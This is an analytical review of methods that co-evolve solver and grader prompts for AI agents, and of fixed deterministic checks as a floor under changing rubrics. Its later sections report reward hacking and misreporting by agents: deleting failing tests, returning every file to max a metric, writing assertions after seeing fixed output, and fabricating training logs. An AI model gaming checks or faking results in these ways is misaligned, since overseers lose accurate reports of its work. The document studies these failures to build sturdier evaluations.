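| Method | Finance Agent Benchmark | τ²-Bench | GDPval | SpreadsheetBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting solver | 92.8 | 80.3 | 47.6 | 72.6 |
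| SkillOpt, initial grader | 94.0 | 84.7 | 48.8 | 81.6 |
| GEPA, initial grader | 94.4 | 83.3 | 50.7 | 82.8 |
| DUET, changing grader | 96.5 | 89.4 | 52.2 | 84.7 |
| SkillOpt, benchmark's evaluator | 95.7 | 83.9 | 47.1 | 83.4 |
| GEPA, benchmark's evaluator | 95.9 | 82.0 | 50.7 | 83.0 |
| DUET, benchmark's evaluator | 96.0 | 86.1 | 54.9 | 84.7 |

The clearest gain is on SpreadsheetBench, where DUET's solver completed about 38 more of the 315 test tasks than the starting solver did.

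DUET's leads over the fixed-grader methods are much smaller. On GDPval, it leads GEPA by less than one task out of 49. On the Finance Agent Benchmark, the starting solver was only 7.2 points short of a perfect score, which left little room for any method to outscore the others by much. DUET gained about half of those points.

DUET still scored highest on every benchmark when all three methods trained with the benchmark's own evaluator, so some of its advantage also comes from how it edits the solver. For example, its update agent can inspect the files and search the web.

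DUET did about as well with a changing grader as with the benchmark's evaluator. With the changing grader, it did better on two benchmarks, equally well on one and worse on one. I find this more impressive than its lead over SkillOpt and GEPA, because the changing grader started from an empty prompt and its updates used no reference answers.

### The graders' gains were less consistent

To test the graders, Gao and colleagues collected pairs of outputs that the outside evaluator had ranked. A grader scores each output separately and gets full credit if it scores the better one higher, or half credit for a tie. The worse answer in each Finance Agent Benchmark pair has more citations, and the worse workbook in each GDPval pair has more filled and formatted cells, so a grader that rewards appearances would do badly.

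| Benchmark | Pairs | Starting grader | DUET's grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 78 | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| GDPval | 34 | 68.4% | 78.5% |
| τ²-Bench | 25 | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 95 | 71.9% | 72.8% |

The two larger gains amount to between five and six pairs on the Finance Agent Benchmark and between three and four on GDPval. Gao and colleagues suggest that the other graders barely improved because their pairs contrast a success with a failure, a coarse difference that the starting grader could already detect. That may be true of τ²-Bench, but it doesn't fit SpreadsheetBench, where the starting grader scored only 71.9% and had plenty of room to improve.

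Some of the GDPval gain may come from the grader formatting its verdicts better rather than judging better. The learned GDPval prompt has a whole section on output format, because a program had failed to read some of the grader's verdicts. In one case the program found no score and recorded a default middle value for a run that the grader had called excellent. Fixing this makes the measurements more accurate without making the grader a better judge of workbooks. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the program failed to read a verdict.

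With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Opus 4.8, the solver and grader did not improve together. On τ²-Bench, the solver rose from 83.3 to 89.6 while the grader fell from 74.1% to 73.6%. On SpreadsheetBench, the grader rose from 45.0% to 55.0% while the solver rose only from 62.2 to 62.9.

### Solvers improved without better graders

Gao and colleagues changed parts of DUET and reran it on the Finance Agent Benchmark.

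| Version | Solver score | Grader agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 92.8 | 67.9% |
| Full DUET | 96.5 | 75.0% |
| Larger edit budget | 95.7 | 74.2% |
| Both prompts updated every round | 95.4 | 70.1% |
| Only the grader updated | not updated | 68.8% |
| No edit limit | 95.7 | 67.2% |
| Tasks taken in turn, without the selector | 95.9 | 62.7% |
| Adversarial starting prompts | 95.8 | 68.8% |

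Alternating updates beat simultaneous ones by 1.1 points for the solver and 4.9 for the grader. This fits the claim that alternation helps the update agent see which change worked. But the simultaneous version also makes twice as many rewrites per round, and the grader's 4.9-point difference is about four pairs out of 78.

Updating only the grader raised its agreement by less than a point. Gao and colleagues conclude that a grader needs a changing solver to expose new problems. But a changing solver isn't enough, since the graders in the versions without the edit limit or the task selector finished below their starting point.

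Those versions also give reason to doubt that a better grader produced the better solver. Without the selector, the grader's agreement fell by 5.2 points, but the solver reached 95.9, above the 94.4 that GEPA reached with the initial grader.

The adversarial run gave a similar result. Its starting prompts told the solver to speculate and omit sources, and the grader to ignore accuracy. DUET removed the harmful instructions in its first updates, and the solver rose from 91.1 to 95.8. The grader went only from 68.0% to 68.8%. (Its low starting point had little to do with the bad prompt, because the empty prompt scored 67.9%.)

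The agreement test measures only scores, however, while the solver's update agent also reads the critiques. A grader might get better at explaining that a source is missing without getting better at ranking two answers. On the Finance Agent Benchmark, the full system beat a version that updated the solver using only the initial grader, so the changing grader may have helped in a way the test doesn't measure.

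### DUET avoids the score-coupled rule

DUET accepts or rejects a grader edit solely by the edit's size, not by whether it raises the solver's score. Its results therefore don't contradict the experiment in which score-coupled updates made solvers worse.

For each grader rewrite, the agent that proposes the edits sees the solver's scores on the tasks, along with the critiques, files and earlier edits. Its instructions tell it to find general faults in the grading, check them against the files and look up current grading practice. They also tell it to judge past edits by how the same batch of tasks did later, and not by scores from different rounds, "which come from different graders". But the later scores for the same batch also come from a different grader. Because the agent is told to build on edits that helped, it could mistake a more lenient grader for a better one. This influence is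 weaker than that of the score-coupled rule, because it affects only which edits the agent proposes.

One clause in the learned finance grader shows how hard such an influence would be to detect. An answer can earn 7 or 8 out of 10 even when the saved sources don't contain the text of the company filing it cites for an important figure, as long as it cites the right filing, flags the figure as unverified, and has consistent numbers. This may be a fair correction, because the search tool often fails to load filings, but it may also accommodate a solver that can't open them. To find out, a person would have to check early answers that the last grader scores higher than the first one did.

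In the closest precedent, Chen and colleagues ran DecoEvo without its verification step and found that unchecked edits helped GPT-4o but neither of the small models. DUET's success fits that pattern, because its update agent runs on a much stronger model and can compare critiques with the files. A direct test would be to rerun DUET and accept grader edits only when they raise the solver's average score.

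### Without labeled validation

DUET does use labels in one step, when it tests both agents on a validation set after each round. It uses the results to decide when to stop and to choose the final solver and grader, which may come from different rounds. Perhaps some runs went wrong and still produced a good solver and grader because of these tests.

Gao and colleagues checked this on GDPval by running DUET for 50 rounds without validation and keeping the last versions of the solver and grader. The solver scored 53.1, compared with 52.2 when they used labels to choose the version. The grader's agreement rose from 68.4% at the start to 74.0%, below the 78.5% it reached when they used labels. On this benchmark, at least, the solver's gain didn't depend on labels.

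The labels could hardly have had much effect, since GDPval's validation set has only three tasks. A full run can produce 20 solver versions. If each had an even chance of winning each task, there would be a 93% chance that at least one won all three by luck ($1 - 0.875^{20}$). *SAGE* (2026) describes the same weakness in SkillOpt, which can keep edits that did well only by luck on a small, noisy validation set.

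### No human judges

No person judged the outputs, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. *GDPval* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that its automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If DUET's researchers used that grader, and its mistakes were unrelated to the learned grader's, then the learned grader's 10-point rise in agreement with it would mean a rise of only about 3 points in agreement with experts. The rise may be larger, because the researchers kept only pairs with a reliable reference preference. Experts needed over an hour for each comparison in the original benchmark, so one expert could judge DUET's 34 test pairs in about a week.

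## Fixed deterministic checks as a floor under a changing rubric

Some checks need neither an expert nor a judge model. If the task is to add a column of totals to a workbook, a program can open the file, recalculate it, and confirm that no cell shows an error and that every total is right. A *deterministic floor* is a set of such checks that developers fix before optimization starts. Every answer must pass them, however the rubric changes. A floor is less useful for the headache question. A program could check that the answer gives a dose in milligrams and that the daily total stays under a limit, but not whether the answer explains who should avoid ibuprofen.

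Developers can use a floor of fixed checks as a gate, giving no credit to an answer that fails a check. They can also report the pass rate on these checks as a separate series next to the rubric score, or use the checks to veto changes to the rubric.

*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combines versions of all three. It studies agents that follow written procedures. Rubrics score how an agent worked, and an external verifier checks the finished result. A run becomes training data only if it scores at least 0.95 on the rubric and passes the verifier. The paper reports the verifier's pass rate in its own column. When a model proposes a rubric revision, a hard gate rejects it if, for instance, it would give credit for a step without evidence that the agent took it.

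*RubricOpt* (2026) gives a reason not to leave the veto over rubric changes to a model. In one round, a model audited a revised rubric and passed it eight out of eight, but a deterministic gate then rejected it. The gate checks, among other things, that only the permitted parts of the rubric have changed, and it restores the old wording of any part that breaks a rule. Such checks can keep an edit within bounds without showing whether the edit is good.

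### Gating the score instead of averaging

Write $S$ for the rubric score and $f_j$ for the verdict of check $j$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The gated score is

$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \prod_j f_j$$

so a single failed check brings the score to zero. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, gets the same result by subtraction in its single-turn tasks. It takes 1 off the score for each mandatory criterion that an agent fails and stops at zero, and since the score can't exceed 1, one failure is enough. Where the benchmark ties a code check to a criterion, the check overrules the judge.

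The obvious alternative is a weighted average, in which $F$ is the share of checks passed:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = aF + (1-a)S$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and the only check is whether the totals are right. An attractive workbook with wrong totals that earns 0.95 on the rubric gets 0.76 overall. A plain workbook with correct totals that earns 0.60 gets 0.68, so training would favor the wrong one. With a gate, they score 0 and 0.60. Raising $a$ to 0.5 ranks this pair correctly, but an easier rubric could still offset losses on the floor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a weighted sum is also a target, and its weights determine which failures a solver may trade for gains elsewhere.

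Two experiments support gating, although neither involves a changing rubric. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a code verifier with a discriminator, a model that judges whether a solution resembles human work. On a coding task where cheating was easy to learn, adding the two scores still rewarded cheating, while multiplying them brought the reward to zero once the discriminator detected it. On bug fixing, adding or multiplying made little difference. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that its gate worked better than mixing a verifier's reward into every step of a solution at a fixed weight.

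The drawback of a gate is that it gives the solver nothing to learn from if every answer fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore recommends a smooth gate, which multiplies the other rewards by $f\sigma(f)$, where $f$ is a correctness score between 0 and 1 and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-correct one and 0.73 for a correct one. Even this gives no signal on a task where every answer is completely wrong. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instead lets wrong answers keep a fraction $\eta$ of the credit for their working:

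$$g(Y) = \eta + (1-\eta)Y$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a developer applied this gate with $\eta = 0.1$ to a rubric score, a wrong answer could score at most 0.1, however lenient the rubric became.

### A 20-point gain that the floor doesn't share

Suppose a developer tests a solver on 200 tasks before and after a run in which the rubric also changed. The share of tasks on which the solver meets every criterion rises from 70% to 90%. The share that pass the floor moves from 82% to 81%, or from 164 tasks to 162. The standard error of the first floor figure is

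$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{200}} \approx 0.027$$

or about 2.7 points, so a one-point fall is well within the noise.

Comparing the same tasks before and after gives a better estimate of the change. If 12 tasks went from passing to failing and 10 went the other way, the standard error of the one-point fall is 2.3 points, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 3.6. Running each task several times may also help, though repeating a task that always gives the same result adds nothing. By the formula that *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) uses for its own benchmark, three attempts per task would reduce the standard error of a single pass rate from 2.7 points to 1.6 at best.

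The floor rules out a large improvement in what the checks measure, but it doesn't show that the solver got worse or that the rubric got easier. The solver might have learned to label its columns clearly and document its assumptions, which the checks don't measure. To find out, the developer would still have to regrade the old answers under the new rubric.

Averaging the two pass rates would hide the discrepancy. With equal weights, the average rises from 76% to 85.5%, and the floor pass rate would have to fall to 62% to cancel the rubric's gain.

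Even a gated score can rise because the rubric got easier. At the start, 140 tasks met the rubric and 164 passed the floor, so between 104 and 140 did both. At the end, 180 met the rubric and 162 passed the floor, so between 142 and 162 did both. The gated pass rate must have risen by at least one percentage point, even if the solver learned nothing. The gate caps that rate at 81%, the floor's own pass rate, but an easier rubric can still raise it up to that limit. This is a reason to report the floor's pass rate separately even when the floor also serves as a gate.

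At least 18 answers now satisfy the rubric but fail the fixed checks, whereas at the start there may have been none. Reading these first would show whether the rubric had become too lenient or the checks were wrong.

### Training gains that held-out tests didn't confirm

In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) describe a case where code tests exposed a gap between training results and general ability. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight coding model, on 311 short Python problems from MBPP. Fixed unit tests, rather than a written rubric, decide the reward in both conditions, so a higher training score can't come from an easier standard.

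In the tests-only condition, the model writes four to eight programs for each problem, and training shifts it toward those that pass more tests. The co-evolution condition adds a step that reuses these programs to teach the model to evaluate and repair code. The model learns to pick the better program when given one that passed and one that failed, and to write a correct version when given a failed program and its error message. Repair has 20 times the weight of comparison in training. All of this training changes the same adapter, a small set of added parameters equal to about 1% of the model. The "co-evolution" thus takes place within one model, and the model's judgments never affect its reward.

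The researchers planned six iterations, but a server interruption ended the tests-only run after five. They tested both models on 100 other MBPP problems and on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, with five programs per problem. The table gives the share of programs that passed.

| | Training problems | HumanEval | Other MBPP problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 0.7963 | 0.6340 |
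| Tests only, iteration 4 | 0.6486 | 0.8159 | 0.6380 |
| Tests only, iteration 5 | 0.6723 | 0.7963 | 0.6360 |
| Co-evolved, iteration 1 | 0.5933 | 0.7988 | 0.6380 |
| Co-evolved, iteration 5 | 0.6574 | 0.7707 | 0.6280 |
| Co-evolved, iteration 6 | 0.6962 | 0.7744 | 0.6320 |

The co-evolved model's HumanEval score peaked at 0.7988 in the first iteration and then declined, ending lower than before training. Over the same period, its pass rate on the training problems rose by 10 points, so a developer who tracked only those problems would have seen steady progress.

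The decline is weak evidence that the model got worse at programming. The peak is only two programs out of 820 above the untrained model, and the fall from there to iteration 5 is 23 programs, equivalent to fewer than five problems. Each condition also ran with only one random seed. It is safer to conclude that the training gains didn't carry over to HumanEval. The same was true without co-evolution. By iteration 5, the tests-only model had a higher training pass rate than the co-evolved one, but its HumanEval score had returned to its starting value.

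The two models differed much more in how far they had moved from the untrained model. By iteration 5, the co-evolved model's KL divergence from it was 0.0822, about 34 times that of the tests-only model, even though its training penalized divergence more heavily. The average length of its training programs fell from 185 tokens to 95, and then to 86 in iteration 6, while the tests-only model's stayed near 180. These figures are evidence of drift but not of poor quality, since a shorter program can be just as good.

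Batjargal and Tomuro suspect that the exercises and the normal training change the shared adapter in conflicting ways, and they suggest giving each its own adapter. But the co-evolved model also received more updates, and the researchers didn't compare models given equal numbers of updates. Its repair lessons may also explain part of the training gain. When none of the model's programs passed, the lesson used MBPP's reference solution to the same training problem. Learning those solutions could raise the training pass rate without making the model better at programming.

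Unit tests served as the reward throughout, but tests on other problems showed that the training gains didn't generalize. A developer who uses a floor as a gate should therefore take the separately reported series from tasks that the solver never trains on, as Iacob and colleagues did when they compared coders on DeepSWE.

The problem seems common. Batjargal and Tomuro cite *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), in which the agent's reward improved without a matching held-out improvement in 73.8% of attempts to optimize GPU programs and 46.8% of attempts to optimize algorithms.

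### Who has the last word, the check or the judge?

A gate treats a failed check as final, and some developers avoid this because checks can be wrong. *sudo L7*, from the data company Surge AI, tests coding agents on 60 tasks that experienced engineers wrote, such as making an application faster or moving data safely. For 44 of the tasks, a program runs fixed checks, usually the project's own tests. A grader, GPT-6 Sol, receives the results "as evidence, never as a score". It also reads the record of the agent's work and runs the code, then gives a verdict on every criterion.

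Heiner and colleagues designed it this way partly because tests can reject valid solutions, as the workbook checker did when it penalized a correct link to the debt schedule. Tests also miss much of what the benchmark is meant to measure. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two highest of four severity levels. Those two levels contain 374 criteria, and 203 of them concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent truthfully reported what it had checked.

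This arrangement suits a benchmark with a fixed rubric, but it would weaken a floor under a changing one. A grader that can excuse a failed test may become too forgiving, and the test then no longer limits the score. Model graders are not accurate enough to rule this out. In a small study, three candidate graders (not including GPT-6 Sol) each agreed with an engineer on 85% to 86% of verdicts. Two engineers agreed with each other equally often, so the graders did as well as people, but a correctly written test should be wrong less often than that. A developer can get both benefits by giving the test output to the grader and also recording the raw results as a separate series.

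*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* takes a stricter position, recommending against using a model judge for any question that code can settle, such as whether a required file exists or a test passed. A model would only add cost, delay and another source of error. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because a program can determine whether a test passed without establishing that the test was fair. A check's result should be final only if the check rarely rejects good work.

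It also matters when the checks are written. *AEVAL* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at NVIDIA for testing skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that agents use. Before the system was built, an agent tried a skill and failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent repaired the skill, ran it again, and scored it 100% on assertions it had written after seeing the corrected output. The developer's original version still didn't work.

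AEVAL therefore writes the assertions before the agent sees any output, using only the skill's documentation and the result its developer declared. A separate grader then applies them to the first attempt. If the agent had to repair the skill to satisfy an assertion, that assertion fails.

In AEVAL, a language model judges the assertions, and each run produces its own list of them. AEVAL is therefore not a deterministic floor in the sense used here, despite the word "deterministic" in the paper's subtitle. In six runs of one skill, the lists contained 10 to 18 assertions, so Anand and colleagues don't compare pass rates between the two agents they tested. To turn such a list into a floor, a developer would have to freeze it and write code to check the assertions that code can decide.

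### What a floor can't protect

Deterministic checks can settle only a limited set of questions, and even a perfect score on them may mean little. In *sudo L7*, a user asked for a way to split a donation between charities. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and all 267 of its tests passed, but the app already had that feature. The tests checked only whether the new code worked, so they could not detect the duplication, which a good engineer would have pointed out.

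A veto on rubric changes also misses problems that its test cases don't cover. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) examined a veto that tests each revision against a set of labeled cases. The veto accepted one revision that passed only 70.8% of correct reports in some settings, compared with 95.8% for the original rubric. It missed this change because the labeled cases didn't cover the problem.

Fixed checks also stop measuring progress once nearly every answer passes. They can still reveal a later drop in the pass rate, but a small drop is easy to miss. For example, if all the answers in a set of 200 tasks pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

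Solvers can exploit code checks as well as rubrics. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a tool that scored agents on how many of the relevant files they found in a codebase, so an agent could get a perfect score by returning every file. The tool's developer withdrew the measure after a day and replaced it with F1, which also penalizes irrelevant files. In *Right in the Right Way*, too, the code verifier rewarded the cheats, while the learned discriminator detected them. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some checks hidden and reading a sample of the answers that pass.

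None of this helps if the solver can edit the checks. A coding agent with access to its own tests may delete the ones it fails. Stephanie Jarmak, who wrote *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore has her review system read its rules from the main version of the code, not from the agent's proposed version. If the rules are missing, the check fails, because an empty set of rules would approve everything. In *sudo L7*, grading takes place in the container where the agent worked, so Heiner and colleagues copy in the rubric only after the agent has finished, stop any programs it left running, and take the grade directly from the grader's output instead of from a file that the agent could have written.

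Instructions alone are a weaker way to restrict the agent. AEVAL tells agents not to invent outputs because some had produced fake training logs when a computing cluster was unreachable. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent could ignore the instruction, and suggest removing its permission to write to the original skill's folder.

Finally, a supposedly deterministic check can be unreliable. Ge and Zhang (2026), whose results appear in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, studied automatic builds in 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers had rerun 3.2% of the builds without changing the code, and about two-thirds of those gave a different result. Developers presumably reran the builds they already distrusted, so the rate for all builds must be much lower. Still, a run in which the checker crashes or times out should count as undecided, and the developer should record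 every retry, because a system that retries until the check passes will collect answers that passed by luck.

### No experiment has removed only the floor

The direct way to learn what a floor contributes is to remove the fixed checks on the solver's answers from a system whose rubric changes and leave everything else unchanged. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

In *SkillCoach*, Zhu and colleagues made the opposite comparison by training two small models on runs that passed the verifier, with or without also requiring a high rubric score. With the verifier alone, the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy fell from 8% to 6%, and the 9-billion-parameter model's rose from 14% to 18%. When the runs also had to score highly on the evolved rubric, the models reached 24% and 32%. The fixed check alone was therefore a poor way to choose training examples. But the researchers didn't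 train a model on runs chosen by the rubric alone, so the results don't show whether the verifier helped.

Of the safeguards removed in other experiments, EvoLM's format check is probably the closest, though it applies to the rubrics and not to the solver's answers. With the reward for the gap between two answers but no format check, only 67% of the rubrics were still valid after 1,000 steps, and the solver scored 34.5 on the writing benchmark AlpacaEval. When Li and colleagues restored the check, the solver scored 42.2. Double Ratchet's metric collapsed when its anchor guards were removed, but those guards rely on trusted labels, so they are also a different kind of protection.

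In *MetaRubric*, removing the checks for evidence in an answer while the rubric kept changing lowered scores by 1.22 points on one benchmark and 2.59 on another. It isn't clear that code performs those checks. *Verify by Doing* (2026) reports lower scores without active inspection of an agent's work, but the inspector is also an agent and can change its methods during the run.

A test would need four runs from the same starting model, one for each combination of a fixed or changing rubric with or without a floor. The two fixed-rubric runs would show how much the floor helps when the rubric doesn't change, and any extra benefit under the changing rubric would come from limiting co-adaptation. Copying a partly trained solver and training the copies separately, as Tian and colleagues did, would save compute. The final scoring would have to use other tasks and include some checks that weren't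 part of the floor, since the solvers trained with a floor would otherwise have the advantage of having trained on the same checks. The test would also need enough tasks. If about as many results changed between two runs as in the 200-task example, their scores would have to differ by nearly 5 points to stand out from chance.
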